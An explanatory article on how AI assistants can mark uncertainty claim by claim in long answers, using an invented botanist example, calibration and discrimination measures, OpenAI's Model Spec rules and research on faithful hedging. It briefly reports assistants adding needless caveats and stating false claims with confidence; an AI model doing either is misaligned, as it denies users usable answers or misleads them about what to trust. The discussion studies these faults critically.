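# How an AI assistant should mark uncertainty inside a long answer

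## What claims, confidence and markers are

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often answer a question with several paragraphs, and one answer can contain dozens of factual statements. The language model behind the assistant generates this text from patterns it learned in training, and its training supports some statements better than others. One statement may repeat a fact that appeared thousands of times in the training data, while the next is close to a guess. The assistant often states both in the same assured tone.

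Marking uncertainty inside an answer means showing which statements are less certain at the point where they appear. An assistant can put "probably" in front of a doubtful statement or attach a percentage to it. It can also replace the statement with a vaguer one that is more likely to be true, or leave it out. All of these methods depend on an estimate of how reliable each statement is. Any of them can fail by filling the answer with caution without showing the reader which statements are more likely to be wrong.

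### An answer with eight claims

In an invented example, a user asks about a nineteenth-century botanist and the assistant answers, "She was a botanist, born in Scotland in 1841, who studied mosses and published a flora. She taught in Edinburgh, wrote to Darwin and won a medal in 1889." (A flora is a book cataloguing the plants of a region.) The answer makes eight statements that can be checked separately. Six are true, but the botanist was born in 1847 and never won the medal.

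| | Claim | Model's confidence | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | She was a botanist | 0.95 | True |
| C2 | Born in Scotland | 0.95 | True |
| C3 | Studied mosses | 0.90 | True |
| C4 | Published a flora | 0.90 | True |
| C5 | Taught in Edinburgh | 0.70 | True |
| C6 | Born in 1841 | 0.60 | False (1847) |
| C7 | Wrote to Darwin | 0.45 | True |
| C8 | Won a medal in 1889 | 0.30 | False |

In this example, a developer gets the confidence figures by having the model answer the same question twenty more times and counting how many of the new answers contain each claim. The claim that she was a botanist appears in nineteen, which gives 0.95, and the medal appears in six, which gives 0.30. Researchers use counts like these to estimate a model's *intrinsic confidence*, which is its own confidence in a claim, regardless of how confident the answer sounds.

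A *claim*, or atomic claim, is one statement in an answer that a person could check as true or false on its own. The unit comes from work on measuring factual accuracy. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) had people split machine-written biographies into the smallest statements that still carried information. ChatGPT's biographies at the time averaged about 155 words and 35 such statements, or 4.4 per sentence. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some of the statements and not others. The first sentence about the botanist is similarly mixed. Four of its five claims are true, so a "probably" at the front would cast doubt on those four in order to flag the false one. Splitting finely also seems to help with estimating confidence. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for spotting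 likely errors and found that scoring claim by claim generally worked better than scoring sentence by sentence.

The definition is hard to apply cleanly. "True" in such studies usually means that a chosen source supports the claim, but sources can be wrong and checkers make mistakes. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 statements that their annotators had labelled unsupported in answers from the search service PerplexityAI. Five were subjective, three were annotation errors, and one traced to an inconsistency within Wikipedia. Counting claims also treats them as equally important, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the same measure, keeps that assumption, but a reader who wants to cite the botanist's flora will care very little about the medal. Advice and opinion are also much harder to break into checkable claims than a biography is.

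### Why one score for the whole answer is not enough

A single confidence number for the whole botanist answer would give the reader no reason to look up the medal first. If the number is the share of claims likely to be true, it is the average of the eight confidences, 0.72, which is close to the actual share of six in eight, or 0.75. If it is the chance that the answer contains no errors, and the claims are independent, it is the product of the eight confidences, about 0.04. A reader might accept everything after seeing 0.72 or reject the whole answer after seeing 0.04.

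Developers face the same split when they report error rates. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gives two rates for each model. For the older model o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The response rate was nearly double the claim rate for o3 but about equal to it for gpt-5-thinking, so a reader could not infer one rate from the other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update on later models, also reports both rates, with factual error rates roughly 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts the company picked because models tend to fail on them. These rates help someone choose between models but not judge a particular answer.

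A standing disclaimer, such as a line under the chat window warning that the assistant can make mistakes, has this same fault and doesn't give a number either. The warning applies equally to the botanist answer and to any other. If anything, it becomes less useful as error rates fall, because the reader has to search through more true claims to find each false one.

### Confidence, markers and hedges

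*Confidence* is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a claim is to be true, and it means little unless you know whose estimate it is. The model repeats the birth year 1841 in twelve of twenty answers, so its intrinsic confidence is 0.60. The same model might write "95% sure" when asked directly. A separate program trained to predict errors might give 0.50, and a reader who sees the date without qualification may take it as certain. Much of the difficulty in marking uncertainty is getting these four confidences to agree.

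A *marker* is any sign attached to part of an answer that shows the reader how much to rely on that part. A *hedge* is a marker in ordinary words, like "probably" or "I think". A percentage in parentheses or a coloured highlight is a marker but not a hedge. The disclaimer under the chat window is not a marker, because it isn't attached to a particular part of the answer.

Marking one claim as uncertain also affects how readers see the unmarked claims. If the assistant hedges its claim about the medal but not its claim about mosses, the claim about mosses seems more certain by contrast. This only works if the assistant hedges selectively.

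### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good or bad in two separate respects. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that are true at that confidence. Of all the claims that carry a confidence of 0.9, nine in ten should be true, and likewise at every other level:

P(claim is true | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

This is a property of large collections of claims. The botanist answer has only one claim at 0.60, and one false claim is almost no evidence about whether 0.60 was the right figure.

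*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. One way to measure it is to pair every true claim in the table with every false one and count how often the true claim has the higher confidence. It does in eleven of the twelve pairs. The exception pairs the letter to Darwin, which is true and has a confidence of 0.45, with the wrong birth year, which has 0.60.

Now suppose the assistant hedges all eight claims equally, at 0.75. Six of the eight are true, so its calibration on this answer is perfect. But because all the claims have the same confidence, the reader can tell that about two are probably wrong but not which ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the same point with a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, which gives it perfect calibration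 but zero discrimination. They add that cognitive scientists call a similar property of human judgement "resolution", and have argued that it reveals more about how well people know their own accuracy than calibration does.

Confidence figures can also rank claims well but be too low. Halving every figure in the table leaves the order of the claims unchanged, so the true claim still has the higher confidence in eleven of the twelve pairs. But the average confidence drops to 0.36, and every claim is now rated more likely false than true. A reader who took the numbers at face value would reject a mostly correct answer, though the numbers would still be just as useful for deciding what to look up first.

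Discrimination helps that second reader choose which claims to check. If the assistant hedges only the claims with confidence below 0.65, which are the birth year, the letter to Darwin and the medal, a reader with time to check three claims can check those. The reader will find both errors and waste one search. If the assistant hedges every claim equally, the reader has to pick three at random and would catch both errors about one time in nine.

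Real confidence estimates separate correct answers from wrong ones less cleanly than those in the botanist table. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The botanist table scores 0.92, because the correct answer has higher confidence in eleven of the twelve pairs. Most values fell between 0.70 and 0.85 in the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, which covered factual questions that models answered without search tools.

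Confidence can also be well calibrated for whole answers but poorly calibrated for the claims inside them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, measured both for seven open models on biographies and other long answers, and found consistently larger errors for single claims. For biographies by Llama 3 8B, a small model, their best method gave confidence that differed from the actual share of true statements by an average of 5.6 percentage points for whole responses and 10.0 points for single claims. This is probably because averaging over an answer lets too much confidence in one claim cancel too little in another, which doesn't help a reader who relies on one particular claim.

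### Partial abstention

Instead of hedging doubtful claims, an assistant can use *partial abstention*, which means answering the question but leaving out claims in which the model's confidence is too low. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of when models decline to answer, uses the term more broadly for any mixture of answering and declining, including a reply that first refuses and then offers a guess.

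How many true claims an assistant must drop to remove its errors depends on discrimination. If it drops every claim with confidence below 0.50, the botanist answer loses the true claim about the letter to Darwin and the false one about the medal, but keeps the wrong birth year. Raising the cutoff to 0.65 removes both errors and leaves five true claims, with the letter still missing. Losing one true claim in six is mild compared with the losses in a simulation by Yona and colleagues. They gave an imaginary model the same 25% error rate as the botanist answer, well-calibrated confidence and a discrimination figure of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. Even with a discrimination figure of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work, it lost about 28%. The main argument for hedging is that it keeps those correct answers in the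 response, provided the hedges are on the right claims.

### From short answers to long ones

The first work on the subject dealt with one answer to one question. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) introduced *linguistic calibration*, the match between the confidence or doubt in a chatbot's wording and the chance that its answer is correct. The researchers put trivia questions to BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot built for small talk. It answered about 29% of them in confident language, and only about 14% of those answers were right. They then trained a second program to predict whether an answer was correct and used its predictions to control the wording, so that answers likely to be wrong began with something like "I'm not sure, but". On the 3,793 questions in the final test, the number of confident answers fell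 from 1,062 to 72, and their accuracy rose to 38.9%. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had the model produce the estimate itself. They trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction problems to follow each answer with a confidence such as "61%" or "medium", then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, its calibration error was 16.4 points, against 31.1 for a baseline that gave every answer the same probability. On multiplication and division, the baseline did better, with an error of 8.5 points against the model's 19.0, because those problems were about as hard for the model as the ones in training.

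From 2024, researchers turned to long answers. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, pointed out that earlier methods could not calibrate the many claims in a long text, and trained a model to write paragraphs with confidence statements in them. Zhang and colleagues first posted their claim-level measurements the same year. By 2026, Bouchard and colleagues could sort a family of methods by how they split an answer, score the pieces and combine the scores. They framed the task partly as asking "where are the likely errors?" Methods built for short answers had worked poorly on long ones. One reason, according to Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) in *IUQ*, is that a long answer is often coherent even when parts of it are false, so a reader who judges it by its coherence gets no warning.

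## What developers ask an assistant to do when it is unsure

Some AI developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. One of these, OpenAI's Model Spec, covers uncertainty in detail, down to the phrases an assistant should use. Most of these rules are in the "Express uncertainty" section of the October 27, 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). They are guidelines, the weakest of the Spec's five levels of authority, so the assistant can set them aside when the context suggests that the user wants something different.

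### OpenAI's rules

The assistant should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. This matters more when the assistant is less sure, and the warning should be more explicit when a wrong answer could do more harm. A curator writing a label for the botanist's portrait needs to know that her birth year is doubtful, but someone who only wants to know what she studied probably doesn't.

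Under this rule, whether an assistant hedges a claim depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the claim is to be true. An assistant might reasonably hedge a drug dose with a confidence of 0.95 but not a historical detail with a confidence of 0.80, so the hedge would be on the claim that is more likely to be right. Readers can still take the hedge as advice to check the dose, which is probably what OpenAI wants, but they can't use it to tell which claim is more reliable.

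OpenAI also wants the assistant to try to reduce its uncertainty before hedging. In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay, and the assistant should search the web and give a dated estimate, which is about 6.97 million. The answer marked as a violation gives the 2022 census figure of about 6.11 million as if it were current. Hedging that figure would have been better than presenting it as current, but a search makes the hedge unnecessary.

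When doubt remains, the assistant should express it in conversational language and avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer explicitly asks for them. OpenAI suggests "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" when the assistant has no leading guess, and "I think", "I believe" or "It might be" when its guess has a decent chance of being wrong. If the reason for the doubt could matter to the user, the assistant can name it, as in "If my information is up to date".

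An assistant should express uncertain numbers as round figures or ranges, or with words like "about". OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks how many species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) went extinct in the last ice age. Both "over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable, but "127" is a violation. The exact figure suggests that somebody has an exact count. A rounder figure is also more likely to be true. The botanist's birth year of 1841 is wrong, but "in the 1840s" would have been right.

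Another of OpenAI's examples comes closest to marking claims one by one. A user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation, and neither company has given a reason. The good answer attributes one motive to reports, says another "might" be true, and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects an answer that states a motive as fact, and also one that says only that the whole matter is speculation. The second is accurate, but it gives the user no motive to consider and no way to tell a reported motive from a guess.

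OpenAI is less demanding about where the qualifier goes. It lets an assistant that is unsure about a significant part of its response add one near that part or at the end. A qualifier at the end can work if it is specific. "Please check the dates" at the end of the botanist answer would point the reader to the birth year and the medal, which are the two errors. "Some of these details may be wrong" would be no more useful than the standing disclaimer under the chat window.

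The assistant should omit a detail it is uncertain about if the response doesn't need it. This rule is in a different section, on avoiding factual errors, and has more authority because only an explicit instruction can override it. If the user asked who the botanist was, the medal is an obvious detail to omit. If the user asked what prizes she won, the medal would be the answer, and the assistant would have to hedge it or admit it doesn't know.

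### Later versions and other developers

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering). Premises matter here because an assistant can hedge the wrong claim. If a user asks what year the botanist won her medal, "I think it was 1889" expresses doubt about the year but not about whether she won the medal.

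A larger rewrite followed on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganized the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. "Express uncertainty" was not part of the style section in 2025, although a preference for "I think" over "60%" is close to a style rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The 2025 rules are therefore still a reasonable guide to OpenAI's approach, but their exact wording may have changed.

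Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more general. Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence and reasoning. The difference fits a broader contrast that Mowshowitz draws between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A general instruction can cover cases that nobody wrote an example for, but outsiders will find it harder to test than a rule such as including a percentage, because they need a separate estimate of how confident the answer should be.

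Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. For Google, one team of auditors used a set of 23 rules from 2022 for Sparrow, a research chatbot, as the closest equivalent.

### Whether models follow the rules

In the *SpecEval* audit, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They broke the three documents into 118 statements and had GPT-4.1 write test prompts, keeping 20 for each statement. Three of the 16 models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also judged whether each response complied with the relevant statement.

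Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, on average across three judges. GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's rules 74% of the time, although the paper's introduction gives 79%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with the Sparrow rules 64% of the time. GPT-4o followed OpenAI's rules more closely than its successor, GPT-4.1, at least when GPT-4.1 was the judge. All of these models are now old, and Anthropic's rules came from its 2023 constitution. The researchers also chose prompts to draw out a mix of good and bad behaviour, so the figures don't show how often models break the rules in ordinary use.

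These averages cover everything from refusals to optimism, so a model could score well overall while hedging badly. Even a separate score for hedging could miss a misplaced hedge. A judge that is given only the prompt, the response and the rule can check whether the response contains a hedge and whether the wording is conversational. It can't check whether the hedge is on the claim the model was least sure of, because it doesn't have the model's confidence in each claim. If the judge also doesn't have the facts, it could pass an answer that hedges the claim about the mosses and states the claim about the medal as fact.

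OpenAI has run a similar test on more recent models. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Spec, with help from models such as GPT-5, and used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking scored almost 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on the part of the Spec called "Do the best work", which in the 2025 version contained the rule on omitting uncertain details. This is encouraging but weak evidence about how the models handle uncertainty. The test averaged fewer than three prompts per point, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, partly because the scores don't reflect how often each situation comes up in real use.

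### A decision rule

The Spec also ranks outcomes, which can help an assistant decide when to hedge. From best to worst, OpenAI lists a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, and an assistant needs to know this to judge whether a hedge is worthwhile. As an illustration, suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.6, 0, −0.4 and −2.

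If *p* is the probability that a claim is true, the expected values of the three options are:

- State it plainly: *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2
- Hedge it: 0.6*p* − 0.4(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.4
- Leave it out: 0

Hedging a claim is better than omitting it when *p* is above 0.4. Stating it plainly is better than hedging when 3*p* − 2 is greater than *p* − 0.4, which happens when *p* is above 0.8. So the assistant should omit claims with *p* below 0.4, hedge those between 0.4 and 0.8, and state the rest plainly.

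Hedging a true claim lowers the score by 0.4, from 1 to 0.6, while hedging a false claim raises it by 1.6, from −2 to −0.4. One hedge on a false claim therefore offsets four on true claims, so hedging is worthwhile when more than one claim in five is false, which is the upper threshold.

The rule gives the following results for the botanist answer, using the model's confidence as *p*:

| | Claim | Confidence | Value if stated plainly | Value if hedged | Best option |
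|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | She was a botanist | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 | State |
| C2 | Born in Scotland | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 | State |
| C3 | Studied mosses | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | State |
| C4 | Published a flora | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | State |
| C5 | Taught in Edinburgh | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Hedge |
| C6 | Born in 1841 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.20 | Hedge |
| C7 | Wrote to Darwin | 0.45 | −0.65 | 0.05 | Hedge |
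| C8 | Won a medal in 1889 | 0.30 | −1.10 | −0.10 | Omit |

The revised answer might read, "She was a botanist, born in Scotland, I think in 1841, who studied mosses and published a flora. She may have taught in Edinburgh and written to Darwin." Given which claims are true, this answer scores 4.8. The original, which states all eight claims plainly, scores 2.0, and a version that hedges all eight would score 2.8.

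Dropping every claim below 0.65 and stating the other five plainly would have scored slightly higher, at 5.0. That is partly luck, because both errors fell below the cutoff and the Edinburgh claim, at 0.70, was true. Going by the confidences alone, the rule has an expected value of 3.65 and the cutoff 3.20.

Now suppose a confident error does much more harm and scores −10 instead of −2. Stating a claim plainly is then worth 11*p* − 10, and the upper threshold rises to 0.96. The lower threshold stays at 0.4 because it doesn't depend on the penalty for a confident error. Even the claim that she was a botanist, at 0.95, now needs a hedge. The assistant would omit the medal and hedge the other seven claims, so it would state nothing plainly. If it used "I think" for all seven, the reader could no longer tell that the birth year was less certain than the mosses. Knowing which claims are weak matters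 more when the stakes are high, but with only one kind of hedge, the reader learns less about this as the stakes rise. The assistant would need stronger and weaker hedges, or it could look some of the claims up, as OpenAI prefers.

Fixed thresholds also need well-calibrated confidence. If every confidence in the table were halved and the original values stayed the same, the assistant would hedge the first four claims and omit the other four, including two true ones.

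OpenAI's ranking doesn't guarantee that hedging is ever the best option. If a hedged right answer were worth only 0.2, with the other original values unchanged, the five outcomes would stay in the same order, but the two thresholds would meet at two-thirds. The assistant should then state every claim above that point without a hedge and omit every claim below it. Whether an assistant should hedge at all therefore depends on how much of a true claim's value readers still get when it is hedged.

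OpenAI's examples mostly follow the ranking. One concerns MD5 hashes, codes that a program computes from text. The hash of "hello" is widespread on the web, so the assistant should give it without hedging. A correct answer that begins "If I remember correctly" has "minor issues". The assistant is unlikely to have memorized the hash of "gremlin", so it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong hash is a violation even after "I believe", and a worse one without the hedge.

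For a difficult mathematics problem, admitting failure after several attempts and giving a wrong answer while naming the assumption that might be false are both rated as having minor issues. By the ranking, the wrong answer should be worse. The examples include no explanation, but a plausible one is that the named assumption shows the user where to look for the mistake, whereas a user given a wrong hash with "I believe" in front of it has to check the whole answer. If that is the reason, a wrong claim with a well-placed hedge deserves a better score than one with a vague hedge, and a single value of −0.4 for all hedged errors is too crude.

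### Too many hedges

Under the illustrative values, hedging the first four claims about the botanist would bring a total loss of 1.6 and no gain, since all four are true. The real loss is probably greater, because extra hedges also weaken the useful ones. If an assistant hedges everything, readers have good reason to ignore its hedges. They will then rely on a hedged error as much as on a confident one, so the hedge no longer reduces the loss from the error.

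OpenAI has treated excess caution as a fault in its products. In March 2026, it announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, a model in ChatGPT, reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said that the changes reflected user feedback. An assistant can both add needless caveats and sound too certain if it hedges well-supported claims and states doubtful ones flatly. Cutting the number of hedges would fix the first fault but could make the second worse. User complaints are also an unreliable guide to which caveats are unnecessary, since users often can't tell whether the claim behind a caveat was true.

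### The default against percentages

Conversational hedges are less precise than numbers. Under the decision rule, "I think" could cover anything from 0.4 to 0.8, so the job in Edinburgh at 0.70 and the letter to Darwin at 0.45 might get the same phrase. A reader with time for one search should look up the letter first, but couldn't tell that from the wording. The lost precision matters even more to someone combining several claims or deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

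The main reply is that ordinary wording is easier to read. Eight percentages in two sentences about a botanist would be tiring, and most people asking who she was don't want to do arithmetic. Numbers can also suggest more precision than the estimate has. The confidence of 0.60 in the birth year comes from twelve answers out of twenty, which gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Another twenty answers could easily have given 0.50 or 0.70. Rounding would avoid much of this false precision. The assistant's confidence in the letter also differs enough from its confidence in the job in Edinburgh that even rough numbers would usually put the two in the right order.

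The default seems reasonable for casual questions, and users who want numbers can ask for them. But users have to know that the numbers exist, and someone who reads "I think" two or three times in a fluent answer has little reason to suspect that the model's confidence in those claims ranges from 0.45 to 0.70. Graded wording, such as "probably" for the job in Edinburgh and "possibly" for the letter to Darwin, would recover some of the lost precision without percentages, as long as readers understand the words roughly as the assistant intends.

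## Whether a hedge should report the model's own confidence or the chance of being right

Even if every reader took "probably" to mean about 70%, a developer would still have to decide whether the 70% measures how consistently the model gives the same answer or how often answers like it turn out to be right. The decision rule used one column of numbers for both. Researchers have proposed three things a hedge could report, and the choice among them changes the wording when a model is sure of something false.

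### Three targets

Matching a hedge to the chance of being right is ordinary calibration. A developer can use any evidence to get the stated confidence right, including results from a search engine or a second model.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed the second target, now known as *faithful uncertainty*. Here the wording of each claim should match the model's intrinsic confidence in it. They measure wording by its *decisiveness*, the probability that a reader would give the claim after seeing only the question and the response. For one answer,

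faithfulness = 1 − the average, over all claims, of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|.

If a reader takes all eight claims about the botanist as certain, every claim has a decisiveness of 1. The gaps between 1 and the model's confidence average 0.28, so the answer's faithfulness is 0.72. Needless hedges lower the score just as missing ones do. The formula doesn't include whether the claims are true, so the score would be the same if the botanist had won the medal.

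Band and colleagues define their target by what a reader believes after reading the answer. The reader later faces a related question, such as when the botanist was born, and forecasts a probability for each possible answer. The assistant meets the target if those forecasts are calibrated. In one version of the definition, when the reader gives 70% to the answer they think most likely, that answer should be right 70% of the time. Calibrated forecasts help with decisions because the reader can work out how each option would turn out on average. A curator whose 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time can correctly estimate how often printing a doubtful date will mean reprinting the label, and weigh that against spending a morning in the archive.

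This target applies to a particular reader, and wording that suits one may mislead another. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by treating a hedge as a spread of probabilities that different readers might take from it. In its measure, a wrong answer counts most heavily when readers agree that it is probably right. The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean a fit between readers' beliefs and the truth, which is closer to Band and colleagues' target than to faithful uncertainty.

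### A false date the model always repeats

Suppose the model gave the botanist's birth year as 1841 in all twenty answers instead of twelve, although she was born in 1847. Suppose also that a developer has checked many birth years for which the model gave the same answer every time, and found that 80% were right.

| Target | What the wording should match | Wording for the birth year |
|---|---|---|
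| Calibration | 80% of such dates are right | "Probably born in 1841" |
| Faithful uncertainty | The model gives 1841 every time | "Born in 1841" |
| Calibrated forecasts | The reader should end up at 80% | "Probably" for a trusting reader, no hedge for one who already doubts a fifth of the model's dates |

The flat statement scores perfectly on faithfulness but misleads a reader who trusts it. A calibrated hedge does better, but it can't identify 1841 as the mistake, because the four in five unanimous dates that are right get the same "probably".

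Errors like this are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in its default response and in 15 further samples. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B, its discrimination score was 0.88 for separating inconsistent errors from right answers, but 0.46 for self-consistent errors, which is slightly worse than guessing.

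### The argument for faithful uncertainty

Yona returned to the subject in 2026 with Geva and Matias, in the paper that supplied the simulated cost of abstention. Yona and colleagues make the following argument:

1. A model's confidence only partly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and this may be a fundamental limit.
2. A model that has to avoid errors must therefore withhold many right answers.
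3. Confident errors are the ones that damage trust, so "hallucination" should mean a confident error and not just any error.
4. A hedged answer keeps the information without the false confidence, so the model isn't forced to choose between answering flatly and abstaining.
5. Faithful hedging is achievable, because the model only has to match its words to its own state and doesn't have to know the truth.

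They restrict the argument to short factual questions with clear answers, and mainly to models without search tools.

### Can models tell their right answers from their wrong ones?

The published discrimination figures, mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, support the first premise as a description of common methods, but they are weaker evidence of a fundamental limit. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to flag invented names, dates and citations. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe scored 0.87 and a version that also adjusted the model slightly scored 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. On trivia questions, the better probe reached 0.98, above the 0.95 at which Yona and colleagues estimate that abstaining would sacrifice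 few correct answers.

Trivia questions mostly concern well-known facts, though, and Yona and colleagues focus on obscure ones. On SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, Obeso and colleagues had the model stop answering whenever a probe's score got too high. Reducing errors meaningfully still meant losing about half of the correct answers. The first premise therefore holds for obscure facts, but part of the gap on other material came from weak methods.

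Yona and colleagues consider the objection that models already encode the truth and researchers just need better probes. They doubt that one internal representation of truth covers every rare fact, and they point out that usable confidence signals exist today. The probe results don't settle this, but they complicate the case for faithfulness. Probes are trained on labels for what is true, and a probe trained on one model also worked on other models' text, with performance typically dropping by only 0.02 to 0.04. This kind of probe seems to track the chance of an error more than it tracks the model's own confidence. An assistant that hedged according to a probe could therefore warn readers about more errors and still score worse on faithfulness.

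### What abstaining costs

In the simulation behind the second premise, the model discarded 52% of its right answers to reach a 5% error rate. That 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declined to answer. Out of 100 questions, the model would give 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones and withhold the other 59, so about one in eight of the answers it gave would be wrong.

Yona and colleagues also plotted real models' results and found none that combined many right answers with few errors. Newer models have come closer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54 and a "hallucination rate" of 11%. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. These figures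 imply that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and gave partial answers or none to the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most right, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong.

These results show that a model can answer more than half of a set of difficult questions correctly while getting 5% wrong. We can't tell from them how many right answers Gemini withheld when it abstained.

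### What hedging saves

Defining hallucinations as only confident errors doesn't reduce the number of false statements. If an assistant wrongly writes "I think 1841" and a curator copies the date onto a label without the "I think", the label is as wrong as it would have been without the hedge. The new definition is useful only if hedges change what readers do.

The simulation's score distributions also let us estimate what hedging would achieve. Suppose the model states an answer without a hedge when its confidence is at least 0.8, the upper threshold in the decision rule, and hedges otherwise. Out of 100 answers, it would state about 41 right ones and 6 wrong ones without a hedge, and hedge about 34 right ones and 19 wrong ones. Abstaining on the hedged group would lose those 34 right answers, which supports the fourth premise. But about a third of the 53 hedged answers are wrong, and the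 reader still has to find out which. The 6 confident errors would still count as hallucinations under the new definition.

With the illustrative values from the decision rule, the hedged group adds about 13 points. If a hedged right answer were worth only 0.2 instead of 0.6, the group would lose about 1 point, and abstaining would be slightly better. Hedging leaves the reader to decide whether to use each doubtful answer, so its value depends on how well the reader decides.

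Yona and colleagues also respond to the complaint that users prefer confident answers. They say that their proposal isn't meant for creative work, where hedging would get in the way, and that a hedge on one date or one line of code need not be intrusive. Their reply addresses the concern about clutter, but not the possibility that people asking factual questions also reward an assistant for sounding sure.

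### Whether models can hedge faithfully

According to the fifth premise, a model with a confidence of 0.6 only has to detect that figure and choose words that match it. This is possible in principle, but current models do it poorly. In the 2024 tests by Yona and colleagues, models given an ordinary prompt never hedged, even when their repeated answers disagreed. When asked to express uncertainty, they hedged, but the hedges matched their confidence only weakly.

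Those tests judged the wording as a human reader would, so a model that used "perhaps" consistently but in an unusual sense would have scored badly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, removed that disadvantage by defining hedges separately for each model. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, they took the meaning of a phrase such as "I think" to be the model's average confidence in the sentences where it used the phrase. On new questions from the same dataset, the model's confidence differed from that average by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets the difference was 0.12 to 0.29, enough for a phrase that means 0.7 on one topic to mean 0.5 on another.

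Most models ranked their expressions in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader might learn much more from whether such a model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

### Does the argument carry over to long answers?

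The first premise is at least as strong for long answers if the assistant relies on common measures of uncertainty. The lowest figures that Yona and colleagues cite, 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini, come from biographies. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, the uncertainty measures scored between 0.81 and 0.94 on trivia but no higher than 0.76 on long answers.

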